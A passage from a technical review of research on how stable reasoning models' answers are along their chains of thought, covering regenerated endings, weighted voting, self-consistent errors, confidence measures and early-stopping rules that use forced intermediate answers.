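| HMMT Feb 2026 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 67.8 / 18.1 | 60.2 / 12.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 28.6 | 73.0 / 17.1 |
| Brumo 2025 | 82.8 / 39.0 | 74.8 / 18.3 | 67.6 / 16.5 |

After a quarter of the trace, regeneration reproduced the wrong answer between 6% and 17% of the time on average. These averages limit how many wrong traces could already have been stable. If a share q of wrong traces had a stability of at least 0.9, they alone would bring the average to at least 0.9q. The average on AIME 2025 is 0.171, so q can be at most 0.19. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, q can be at most about 0.07. So for this model and these mixed problems, at least four in five wrong traces had a stability below 0.9 at the quarter mark, counting each problem equally.

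The ceiling is much higher at later cuts and for other models. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers on AIME 2025 had an average return rate of 0.617 at the 75% mark, so up to 69% of them could have a stability of 0.9 or more. The average could also be 0.617 if every wrong trace had a stability near 0.62, and one continuation per trace is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Early in the trace, the gap between right and wrong answers seems to come mostly from how common each answer is. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 74.2% of its AIME 2025 runs, and 26 of the 30 problems were mixed. Even if it always solved the other four, it was right on about 70% of its runs on the mixed problems. After a quarter of the trace, r_C was 73.0%, at most about 3 points above what fresh runs would give, so the opening of a correct trace added little to the chance of its answer. The gap was still wider at this cut than at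 75% (55.9 points against 45.2) because each wrong answer was rare.

### Whether stability improves a vote

A majority vote already uses the frequency of each answer, so adding regeneration to a large vote would not help if regeneration reflected only frequency. Iwase and colleagues tested this with a weighted vote, which also measures how much stability adds beyond frequency.

Each trace gives two answers, the original and the regenerated one. Each distinct answer gets a weight of cⁿ, where c is its share of the pair, and the answer with the highest total weight across all traces wins. With n = 3, an answer that appears twice in a pair gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears once gets 1/8. With n = 1, this is equivalent to an ordinary vote over all original and regenerated answers.

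Their Theorem 1 covers the case of two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let π be the share of original traces that are right. As the number of traces grows, the weighted vote settles on the right answer exactly when:

π > r_W/(r_C + r_W)

An ordinary vote needs π > ½. With only two possible answers, each pair that disagrees contains one right and one wrong answer, so it adds equally to both totals. The result therefore depends only on the pairs that agree. The right answer wins if π·r_C is greater than (1 − π)·r_W, which rearranges to the condition above. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the threshold is 22.3/88.3, or about 0.25. On AIME 2025 it is 0.39. The theorem seems to imply that the vote can succeed even when nearly three-quarters of the traces are wrong.

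But the theorem treats π, r_C and r_W as independent, which they are not in practice. Suppose 40 of 100 traces are right, with r_C = 0.66 and r_W = 0.22. About 26 right traces and 13 wrong ones repeat their answers, so the weighted vote picks the right answer. With only two possible answers, the other 47 wrong traces must have switched to the right one. About 73 of the 100 regenerated answers would then be right, up from 40. A new ending from the same model cannot produce such an improvement if the cut is at a fixed number of tokens. The measured accuracies before and after regeneration were usually close.

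If accuracy stays the same, the number of traces that switch from right to wrong equals the number that switch the other way:

π(1 − r_C) = (1 − π)(1 − r_W)

When π is below ½, this forces r_C below r_W. With two possible answers, the less common one is therefore always less stable, and the range in which the theorem guarantees an advantage is empty. Cutting traces at a percentage of their length can break the equality slightly, but is unlikely to produce an advantage across the whole range between 0.25 and 0.5.

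With three or more answers, the weighted vote can do better than an ordinary one. Suppose that after 75% of the trace, 40 of 100 traces are certain to reach the right answer. The other 60 each have a 75% chance of reaching the same wrong answer and a 25% chance of ending somewhere else. The wrong answer appears in 45 of the original traces and the right one in 40, so an ordinary vote fails. After regeneration, 40 pairs agree on the right answer and about 34 agree on the wrong one. Pairs in which the wrong answer appears only once add less than 3 to its total at a weight of 1/8, so the right answer wins. Regeneration improves the vote when the right answer is less common but more stable, as it is here.

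Situations like this changed the outcome on only a few problems. With a million tokens per problem, the weighted vote raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on FrontierScience-Olympiad from 49.5% to 50.8%, or about one of the 100 problems. With five million tokens, squared weights raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 90% to 93%, or one of the 30 questions. Ministral3-14B gained more, rising from 14.1% to 17.4% on FrontierScience-Olympiad at a million tokens and from 69.9% to 74.0% on Brumo 2025 at five million, but it lost about a point on HMMT. Nemotron2-9B gained nothing on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

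The gains must come from the weighting itself, not from regeneration finding right answers that the original traces missed. For a given number of tokens, a perfect judge choosing from the original and regenerated answers would do almost exactly as well as one choosing from ordinary runs. Stability therefore carries some information beyond frequency, but these benchmarks are small and the gains often amount to one or two questions.

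The weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than an ordinary vote, and up to 21 times fewer, to get 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single run to the best the ordinary vote achieved. These figures include the tokens in the new endings. One of the largest savings was for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where the ordinary vote needed 107,000 tokens per problem to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99% of the way, although the two targets differ by only about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The ordinary vote improves so slowly near its limit that a small advantage in accuracy saves many tokens. At the 90% target, the weighted vote needed about half as many tokens as the ordinary vote, but it needed more for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where voting adds little accuracy.

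### Questions with no correct trace

The reproduction rates in the main table come only from mixed problems, because a problem with no correct traces has no r_C. This excludes many problems in some settings. Ministral3-14B failed all 64 attempts at 53 of the 100 FrontierScience-Olympiad problems, and the other 47 were mixed. Only 9.1% of its runs were right, so the excluded problems account for about 58% of its wrong traces. If a model has learned a false fact or always misreads a question the same way, its wrong answers could be very stable, and they would be among those excluded.

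The analysis by difficulty includes these problems, at least in its binned version, and shows no sharp rise in the stability of wrong answers on the hardest problems. For Ministral3-14B on science problems, the fitted slope was −0.61, which would make wrong answers slightly more stable on harder problems, but the confidence interval ran from −1.98 to 0.55. A model can fail a problem every time while giving different wrong answers, and on difficult science problems the answers may simply be scattered. The average could still hide a smaller number of problems with one very stable wrong answer.

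Such problems exist for short factual questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. They test for this by checking that the model's answer under greedy decoding and 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. This standard is demanding, because a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time would appear in all 15 samples only 3.5% of the time. In the terms used here, a self-consistent error has a stability near 1 before the model has written anything.

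Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much less common as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. None of the models was a reasoning model, and all gave short answers. The result shows that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer without first writing a chain of thought.

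Methods that look for disagreement between samples cannot catch these errors. One such method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. This gap follows almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. A probe on the model's activations, trained and tested on the same kind of question, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

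A second model can provide an independent check that regenerating traces from the original model cannot, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested by adding a probe on another model's activations as that model processed the answer.

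The evidence from longer tasks is weaker. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a language-model agent ten times on each of 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The agent used Llama-3.1-70B and alternated between reasoning and using tools such as search. Of the 94 questions with enough data, the agent answered 62 correctly in at least 80% of runs. On another 21, it was correct in at most 20% of runs but gave the same answer in at least 60%. Only 11 questions fell into neither group.

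The 21 may include many answers that were right but worded differently. Mehta and Datta marked HotpotQA answers by checking whether they contained the expected text. In a later experiment with the same model and benchmark, they also accepted answers that shared enough words with the expected one, and the agent's accuracy was 92.3%. That leaves the equivalent of 7.7 wrong questions in 100. Each question with an accuracy of 20% or less accounts for at least 0.8 of that total, so there were at most nine such questions. The threshold of 60% agreement is also much lower than the one Tan and colleagues used. The study makes it plausible that some questions are consistently answered wrongly in longer tasks, but 21 in 94 is probably too high an estimate.

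Mehta and Datta also measured how similar the model's activations at the fourth step were across repeated runs. On questions where the activations were more similar, the number of steps the agent took varied less, partly because the runs had retrieved the same documents. But average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent consistently got wrong and 0.932 for those it answered accurately, and the difference was not statistically significant.

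Their last experiment changed stability directly. At the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or neutral text of the same length. The instruction reduced variation in the number of steps by 28%, but accuracy was almost the same (90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text). At least in this task, more consistent behaviour did not lead to more correct answers.

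### How stable wrong answers fit with the average gap

Bachmann and colleagues' curves seem to disagree with the reproduction rates. Excluding always-wrong problems doesn't explain this, because the curves also come from mixed problems.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because many pairs of traces can behave alike even when the average gap is large. Suppose a random right trace and a random wrong one from GPT-OSS-120B on the same AIME 2025 problem are each continued from the 75% mark. At the average rates, both answers return in about 59% of such pairs (0.955 × 0.617), only the right one in 37%, and only the wrong one in 3%. A figure showing one pair from this setting would therefore most likely show two stable answers, even though the average gap is 34 points. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, where the same model's wrong answers are less stable, both return in only 15% of pairs.

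The studies also used different models. Bachmann and colleagues drew their curves for two small models without reasoning training, while Iwase and colleagues tested only reasoning models. Iwase and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may widen the gap between right and wrong answers, because it rewards reasoning that ends in a verifiably correct result. They did not test this, and their experiment included no model without such training for comparison.

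## Answer spread and confidence along a trace

Regenerating the end of a trace gives one new answer to compare with the original. Researchers can also measure how much the answers from many points along the trace vary, or how much probability the model assigns them. On average, right answers vary less and get higher probability than wrong ones. The difference is smaller on hard problems. Most of the studies compare answers to different questions, so part of the difference reflects question difficulty.

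### How much the answers vary

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) tested seven open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 questions. Each model wrote one trace per question with greedy decoding. The researchers split each trace wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" suggested a change of direction. They then had the model continue once from the end of each piece, which gave one answer per piece.

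They measured the spread of these answers with Shannon entropy. If p(a) is the share of the n answers that equal a, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all n answers agree and log₂ n when all n differ. If ten continuations of one trace give 46 eight times and 37 twice, the entropy is 0.258 + 0.464, or about 0.72 bits. If ten continuations of another trace give 46 four times, 37 three times, 12 twice and 52 once, the entropy is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits.

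The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, which one the trace ended in, or the order in which the answers appeared. Five answers of 37 followed by five of 46 have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do ten answers that alternate between the two, although the first trace seems to have changed course once and the second never settled on an answer.

On both contests, average entropy was lower for questions a model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. Hammoud and colleagues report only averages, with no AUROC, so it is unclear how much the two groups overlapped. They also plotted the answers for selected questions. The continuations often converged quickly on the final answer when it was right and often scattered when it was wrong. They don't describe a pattern in which a wrong answer stays the same throughout, but a few selected plots can't show that this is rare.

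Each model wrote only one trace per question, so its right and wrong traces came from different questions. The result shows that answers vary less on questions the model can solve, but not whether right traces have less spread than wrong ones on a question the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Trace length is another confound. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* that the shortest traces were right most often, probably because models write more when a question is hard. A longer trace usually has more pieces, which allows a higher entropy. Suppose half the continuations give 46 and the others all give different answers. The entropy is 1.5 bits with 4 pieces but 2.5 bits with 16, even though the same share of answers agree. Hammoud and colleagues' formula does not correct for this.

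The limit of 8,192 tokens per continuation may have added to the spread of answers on hard questions. If a continuation ended without a clear answer, a second model picked out the number that looked most like one, and these numbers could easily differ between continuations.

Hammoud and colleagues also replaced the final answer with the most frequent of the n answers, which raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, or 4 of the 30 questions, and by up to 10 points on AIME 2025. Some of the gain may have come from extra length, because the original trace had to finish within 8,192 tokens, while a continuation from a late point had another 8,192 to use. In one setting accuracy fell by 6.7 points, so on at least two questions the final answer was right and the most frequent one was wrong. This contradicts their remark that they saw no such case.

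### Combining repetition with confidence

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called TRACE for deciding when a model can stop reasoning. The model is forced to answer after each reasoning step, and the score uses the last k answers, with k = 5 in most experiments.

One part of the score is the share of those k answers that equal a given answer a:

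ACS(a) = count(a)/k

The other part is confidence. For each token of a forced answer, Li and colleagues take the entropy of the model's probabilities over the candidate tokens and divide it by the highest value it could have. One minus the average of these values is the confidence c, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token at every position. CTS(a) is the average of c over the steps in the window that gave a. The full score is a weighted average:

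S(a) = α·ACS(a) + (1 − α)·CTS(a)

Reasoning stops when the best answer's score reaches 0.8. Li and colleagues set α to 0.7 or 0.3, and the choice changes the rule a good deal. The table gives the average confidence an answer needs for a score of 0.8.

| Appearances among the last five answers | Confidence needed, α = 0.7 | Confidence needed, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
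| 3 | cannot reach 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 2 | cannot reach 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 1 | cannot reach 0.8 | cannot reach 0.8 |

A single confident answer can never make TRACE stop the reasoning. This matters because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correct value of a sum is 1997/2, but the model's forced answer after the third step was 998, with a confidence of 0.91, because it had left out the last term. It identified the omission in the next step. DEER, which decides when to stop based on the confidence of one forced answer, could have stopped at 998. TRACE's score for 998 at that point was at most 0.41 with α = 0.7, or 0.70 with α = 0.3.

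But if the model had missed the omission and given 998 five times in a row with the same confidence, the score would have been 0.97 or 0.94. The score screens out errors that last a step or two, but a persistent error scores as well as a persistent correct answer. Li and colleagues note that repetition alone can be misleading when a model is consistently wrong.

Li and colleagues' tests of α support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 84.0% with α = 0.3 and 81.5% with α = 0.7, and the other three models showed smaller drops. (Their text describes the opposite pattern, but their table clearly shows this one.) With α = 0.7, an answer that appears five times in a row needs a confidence of only 0.33, so the rule accepts repeated answers in which the model has little confidence. The traces were also longer with α = 0.3, averaging 8,000 tokens rather than 6,700, and the extra reasoning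 could equally explain the higher accuracy.

### Overlap on hard problems

Li and colleagues plotted the distribution of TRACE scores for right and wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks. Right answers mostly scored between 0.8 and 1 on all five. Wrong answers rarely scored that high on MATH or on AMC23, whose questions come from an easier contest than the AIME. The two distributions partly overlapped on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to traces that reach a stable but wrong conclusion.

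Even the clear gaps may be weak evidence about traces that end wrong. In the analysis that Li and colleagues describe most fully, each data point is one reasoning step, and a step counts as right if its forced answer is right. Early forced answers are often wrong and soon change. Later ones are more often right and tend to repeat. Wrong steps would therefore score lower even if every trace reached the correct answer.

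As with regenerated answers, how far to trust a high-scoring answer depends partly on how many answers are wrong overall. Suppose 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones score above 0.8. When Qwen3-8B reasoned to the end, its accuracy was 95.2% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on AIME 2025. Bayes' rule then gives the results below. The last row assumes that more wrong answers score high on AIME, as the overlap suggests.

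| Benchmark | Right answers above 0.8 | Wrong answers above 0.8 | Chance that an answer above 0.8 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80% | 20% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 80% | 40% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the score separates right from wrong answers equally well on both benchmarks, and the AUROC would be identical if the score distributions were the same. Yet about one in 80 high-scoring answers would be wrong on one benchmark and one in seven on the other. A threshold that Li and colleagues recommend for all benchmarks, such as 0.8, can therefore carry very different risks. Anyone relying on individual answers needs to know the error rate above the threshold on problems of similar difficulty, which the average separation does not provide.

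### Confidence in wrong answers rises too

Ballon and colleagues studied confidence without repetition. They gave three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of each option's letter. A model's confidence was the probability of its top choice at that point.

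Confidence rose along the trace whether the forced answer was right or wrong. Before the end, it was 5 to 15 percentage points higher for right answers on GPQA-Diamond and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond the gap stayed about the same for most of the trace, and on MMLU-Pro it shrank. After the complete trace it was close to zero on both for nearly every model. (The exception, Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, had a formatting habit that pushed its forced answers towards option A.)

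Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence and suggest that earlier points in a trace may be better for telling right answers from wrong ones. But the average gap in confidence is an imperfect measure of how well the two can be told apart, because AUROC depends only on ranking and can be high even when the gap is tiny. Ballon and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones at the end of a trace.

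The groups also change as the reasoning goes on. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% after the full trace, so many questions moved from the wrong group to the right one. The average confidence of the remaining wrong answers could rise simply because the less certain mistakes had left the group. Following each question separately would show how much of the increase comes from this change in the groups.

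*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), a later study from the same group, shows that models can be extremely confident in wrong answers. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long these models reason. They compared each completed low- or medium-effort trace with a high-effort trace on the same question, cut at the same number of tokens unless it had already finished. They then measured the probability the model gave each answer option after each trace.

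Carlon and colleagues made eight comparisons, covering two models, two benchmarks and two lower effort settings. In all eight, the completed traces led to the right option more often, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points, but their probabilities had worse log loss. Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct option. The completed traces had better Brier scores in seven of the eight comparisons. The Brier score is the sum of (p_j − y_j)² over the options, where p_j is the probability of option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

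The two scores give different results because they penalize confident mistakes differently. A Brier score cannot exceed 2, while log loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. The table shows this with two invented models answering four-option questions. Model A gives almost all the probability to its choice, so when the model is wrong, the correct option gets only 0.00001. Model B always gives its choice 0.6 and divides the rest equally among the other three options.

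| | Accuracy | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.60 | 3.46 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.68 | 1.26 |

The completed traces resembled model A. In 20.9% to 36.0% of them, the correct option had a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the model's answer was wrong. The same was true of only 0.2% to 11.7% of the matched high-effort traces, although those were wrong more often overall. Requiring higher confidence would probably not filter out many of these mistakes, since the model put nearly all its probability on other options.

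Carlon and colleagues matched the two groups on length, so length can't explain this difference. The groups differed mainly in that the lower-effort traces had reached a conclusion. But the effort setting also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reaching a conclusion.

### Conditioning on a conclusion already written

One explanation for confident wrong answers is that the model computes the probability of its answer from text that already states it. In an example from Ballon and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b answers a question about the density of planets, and its trace ends by giving D as the answer. The probability of D after that sentence mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat what it has just written, so it would be just as high for a wrong letter if the trace had given that letter instead.

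Welch, Konuk and Smith call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026). They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a measurement as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. It gave the same wrong answer with and without reasoning, but it was more confident with reasoning because its confidence rose as the trace converged on 3.

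Welch and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well confidence ranks answers. PRR measures how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are dropped, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but lowered the PRR of the answer's probability from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the model trained to reason reached 80.3% accuracy, but its PRR was 0.011, so its confidence was hardly better than a random ranking.

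They tested the explanation by editing Qwen3-VL-8B's traces on OK-VQA, a set of open-ended questions about images. In 3,900 cases where the model's final answer also appeared in its trace, they masked every mention of the answer in the trace and had the model recompute the probability of that answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

| Text the model saw before its answer | PRR of the answer's probability |
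|---|---|
| Chain of thought, unedited | 0.141 |
| Chain of thought, random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Chain of thought, mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |
| No chain of thought | 0.498 |

The answers were the same in the first three rows, so accuracy could not have changed. Removing the mentions restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, which is strong evidence that the mentions caused most of the loss in this setting. The evidence from MathVista is weaker. Masking the answer helped there too, but masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed numbers needed for the calculation.

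Other results fit the same account. Answers that appeared more often in a trace had higher probability, even among wrong answers alone. Longer traces had lower confidence on average, so length did not cause the higher probability. Welch and colleagues also had models reason and answer repeatedly within one conversation, so that each new attempt followed the model's earlier answers. They describe the result as an extreme form of the same effect.

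Measuring agreement between separate runs mostly avoids the problem, because each run starts without the others' conclusions. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. On MathVista, the PRR of this score rose from 0.345 without a chain of thought to 0.684 with one, and to 0.767 for the model trained to reason. The benefit depends on the task. When the model had to name the breed in a set of pet photographs, reasoning lowered its accuracy slightly, and the PRR of agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

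### Confidence in the tokens of the trace

The studies above measure confidence in an answer. A model also has a degree of confidence in each token of its reasoning, and Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether those values alone could predict if a trace would end correctly. At each position i, they took the k = 20 most likely tokens, with probabilities P_i(1) to P_i(k), and computed:

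c_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j)

This value is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the others then have very small probabilities. With three tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a value of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

Liu and colleagues sampled 128 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, and did the same for MATH and for science and mathematics subjects in MMLU. They trained a small neural network to predict correctness using only the sequence of c_i as input, not the question, the text or the answer. They kept 300 questions from each benchmark for testing.

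The network separated right from wrong traces better when given values from near the end. This held when Liu and colleagues compared 64-token windows at different distances from the end, and when they compared the beginnings and ends of traces at equal lengths. Such a late signal is of limited use for catching a model that settled on a mistake early, because most of the reasoning is over by the time the signal is clear.

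This seems to conflict with Ballon and colleagues' finding that the confidence gap closes at the end, but the two studies measured different things. Ballon and colleagues recorded the probability of an answer letter after the reasoning had finished, when the trace had often already named it. Liu and colleagues' values were recorded while the model was writing its last steps, when it may still be less certain of its next word if the reasoning has gone wrong. Their network could also detect patterns in a sequence that an average would hide.

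The network's success may partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions. The reported AUROC appears to pool traces from all the test questions, and Bulut's early probe scored well across problems but no better than chance among traces for the same problem. Voting gives a cleaner test, since every trace in a vote answers the same question. When Liu and colleagues weighted each trace's vote by the network's score, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, these increases amount to about two more correct answers on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. Such small gains suggest that the scores add little to a vote of 128 traces, although a majority vote is hard to improve on when it is already right most of the time.

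On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice test of logical reading with plausible wrong options, the network's AUROC for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was only modestly above 0.5, however much of the trace the network was given. Liu and colleagues suggest that a coherent trace can easily end in the wrong option on such questions. The network did much better with a 7-billion-parameter model, and it needed only a short stretch from the end of the trace. A weak signal on hard questions may therefore partly reflect the limits of a small model, but two model sizes on one benchmark are too few to show how the signal changes with scale.

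## Asking for the answer before the reasoning ends

Forcing an answer partway through a trace takes less compute than any other way of checking whether a model has settled on an answer early. Several methods treat repeated agreement among forced answers as a sign that it has, and stop the reasoning there to save tokens. Tests of these methods show that a repeated answer is often a placeholder, which the model gives because the prompt requires an answer and later drops.

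### The premise of early stopping

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed an agreement rule in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* for Dynasor, a system that runs reasoning models for many users at once. Every 64 tokens, Dynasor adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. It records what the model writes next, then deletes both the added text and the model's response before the reasoning continues. Like TRACE, the rule computes the share of recent forced answers that agree, here with the newest answer, and stops the reasoning once that share reaches a threshold. Answers that contain hesitation words such as "wait" do not count. At the default setting, three identical answers in a row are enough to stop the reasoning.

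The premise of the stopping rule is that more reasoning is unlikely to change an answer the model keeps repeating, whether or not the answer is correct. On AMC23, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens per question, but its forced answers were typically correct by 830 tokens. Only someone who already knew the correct answer could stop at that point. Fu and colleagues report that the rule saved 11% to 29% of tokens at the same accuracy.

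They also offer a proof that, if the model's next-token probabilities eventually stop changing, enough stable answers would reveal that they have. The number of answers required grows with (M + log(1/δ))/ε², where M is the number of possible answers, δ the accepted chance of error and ε the accepted distance between the probabilities. For two possible answers, a 5% chance of error and a distance of 0.1, this comes to about 500, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A rule that stops after three answers therefore uses far too few for the proof to apply.

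In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded the point after which it never changed. They report that on mathematics problems, models typically reached this point after 60% of the reasoning steps. They then tested two rules for stopping early. One stops after ten identical answers in a row, and the other uses a small network trained to predict from the model's activations whether the forced answer has stopped changing. They conclude that these methods save many tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but their results for a 32-billion-parameter model contradict this for the ten-answer rule on harder questions.

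| Benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, agreement rule | Tokens saved, agreement rule | Accuracy, learned rule | Tokens saved, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% | 86.8% | 33.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% | 90.0% | 17.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% | not tested | not tested |

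The savings help explain the losses. If forced answers stop changing after about 60% of the steps, stopping at exactly that point would save about 40%. The agreement rule saved 75% on MATH-500, so it must often have stopped before the last change. The last change can only be identified afterward, and ten identical answers can easily come before it.

The rule did well on NaturalQuestions, whose short factual questions need almost no reasoning. Liu and Wang found traces in which the model named the right person early and then switched to a wrong one, so stopping early prevented a mistake. They acknowledge that convergence does not guarantee correctness, especially on harder tasks such as GPQA and AIME.

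### What the first agreement is worth

Mo and colleagues tested the premise in more detail. They let each trace finish, saved it, and only then forced answers from its prefixes, usually every 64 tokens. Forcing an answer therefore could not affect the reasoning, and every stopping rule was compared on the same traces. They developed the test on two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and three mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024). Each trace could run to 16,000 tokens, or 32,000 on AIME.

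The trace described at the start repeated 37 ten times before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule that requires three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. Requiring eight would also have returned 37.

When forced to answer before finishing its reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model often gave the same wrong answer three times in a row. Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 of its traces, three for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and looked for the first place where three consecutive forced answers agreed and contained no hesitation words. They found such a place in 1,477 traces. The answer there was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for finished traces.

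In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the model at some point gave three matching answers that differed from its final answer. Of these traces, 620 (84.2%) still ended with the correct answer. In another 186 traces, all the forced answers were the same, and that answer was wrong in only four. These counts and the overall accuracy allow a rough comparison of right and wrong traces, which Mo and colleagues do not make.

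| | Traces that ended right (about 1,360) | Traces that ended wrong (about 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Three matching answers that the model later abandoned | 620 (46%) | 116 (83%) |
| The same forced answer throughout | 182 (13%) | 4 (3%) |

By this measure, right answers were clearly more stable than wrong ones, though the comparison pools different problems, so difficulty and trace length may explain part of the gap. The table also shows why abandoned answers are a problem for early stopping. Traces that ended wrong abandoned an agreed answer more often, but most traces ended right, so stopping at an answer that was later abandoned would usually have prevented the model from reaching the correct one.

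When the last five forced answers in a trace matched, the trace was correct 90.4% of the time, which is no better than the overall accuracy. Only traces whose forced answers matched from start to finish were unusually likely to be correct.

The pattern also appeared in a broader sample of 684 traces from both models and all three benchmarks, which was not filtered for hesitation words. Three matching answers appeared in 679 of the traces, and in half of those they appeared within the first tenth of the trace. At that stage the matching answer was correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the finished traces. When the first agreement came between 40% and 60% of the way through, it was correct 77% of the time.

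### Testing for placeholders

If a model has settled on an answer, it should give that answer however the request is worded. Mo and colleagues tested this by forcing two answers from each prefix of a reasoning trace, one with their own short request and one with the wording from Dynasor. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all 46,360 comparisons, the two wordings gave correct answers about equally often, so the disagreement does not come from one of them being faulty.

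This is good evidence that many early forced answers depend on how the request is worded. A model with a firm but mistaken answer should have repeated it under both wordings. But two wordings can also produce the same placeholder, such as a number copied from the question, so the 46% of early pairs that matched do not all represent settled answers.

One trace shows what placeholders look like. The model had to find a cosine whose correct value was −24/25. Its forced answer was 0 at the first 27 cuts, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It then gave a series of single letters, as if the question were multiple choice, before it reached −24/25 and kept it. Even stopping only after 24 matching answers would have returned 0.

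Another question was what fraction of two feet is three inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, every forced answer was the letter D, although the question was not multiple choice. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut. Before it finished reasoning, the model had apparently just answered in a familiar format.

The model does sometimes settle on a wrong answer, at least by this measure. On a problem with the correct answer 116, its forced answers first moved between 52 and 104. It then gave 154 at each of the last 62 cuts, a stretch of almost 4,000 tokens, and also as its final answer. Even here, a rule that needed three matching answers would have stopped at token 384 and returned 52 instead of 154.

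To find out how common each kind is, two people independently labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. In 24.6% of them, the model had settled on the wrong value. In 56.7%, it had not yet settled on any answer, and the forced answer was an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess. The remaining 18.7% were format artifacts such as the letter D.

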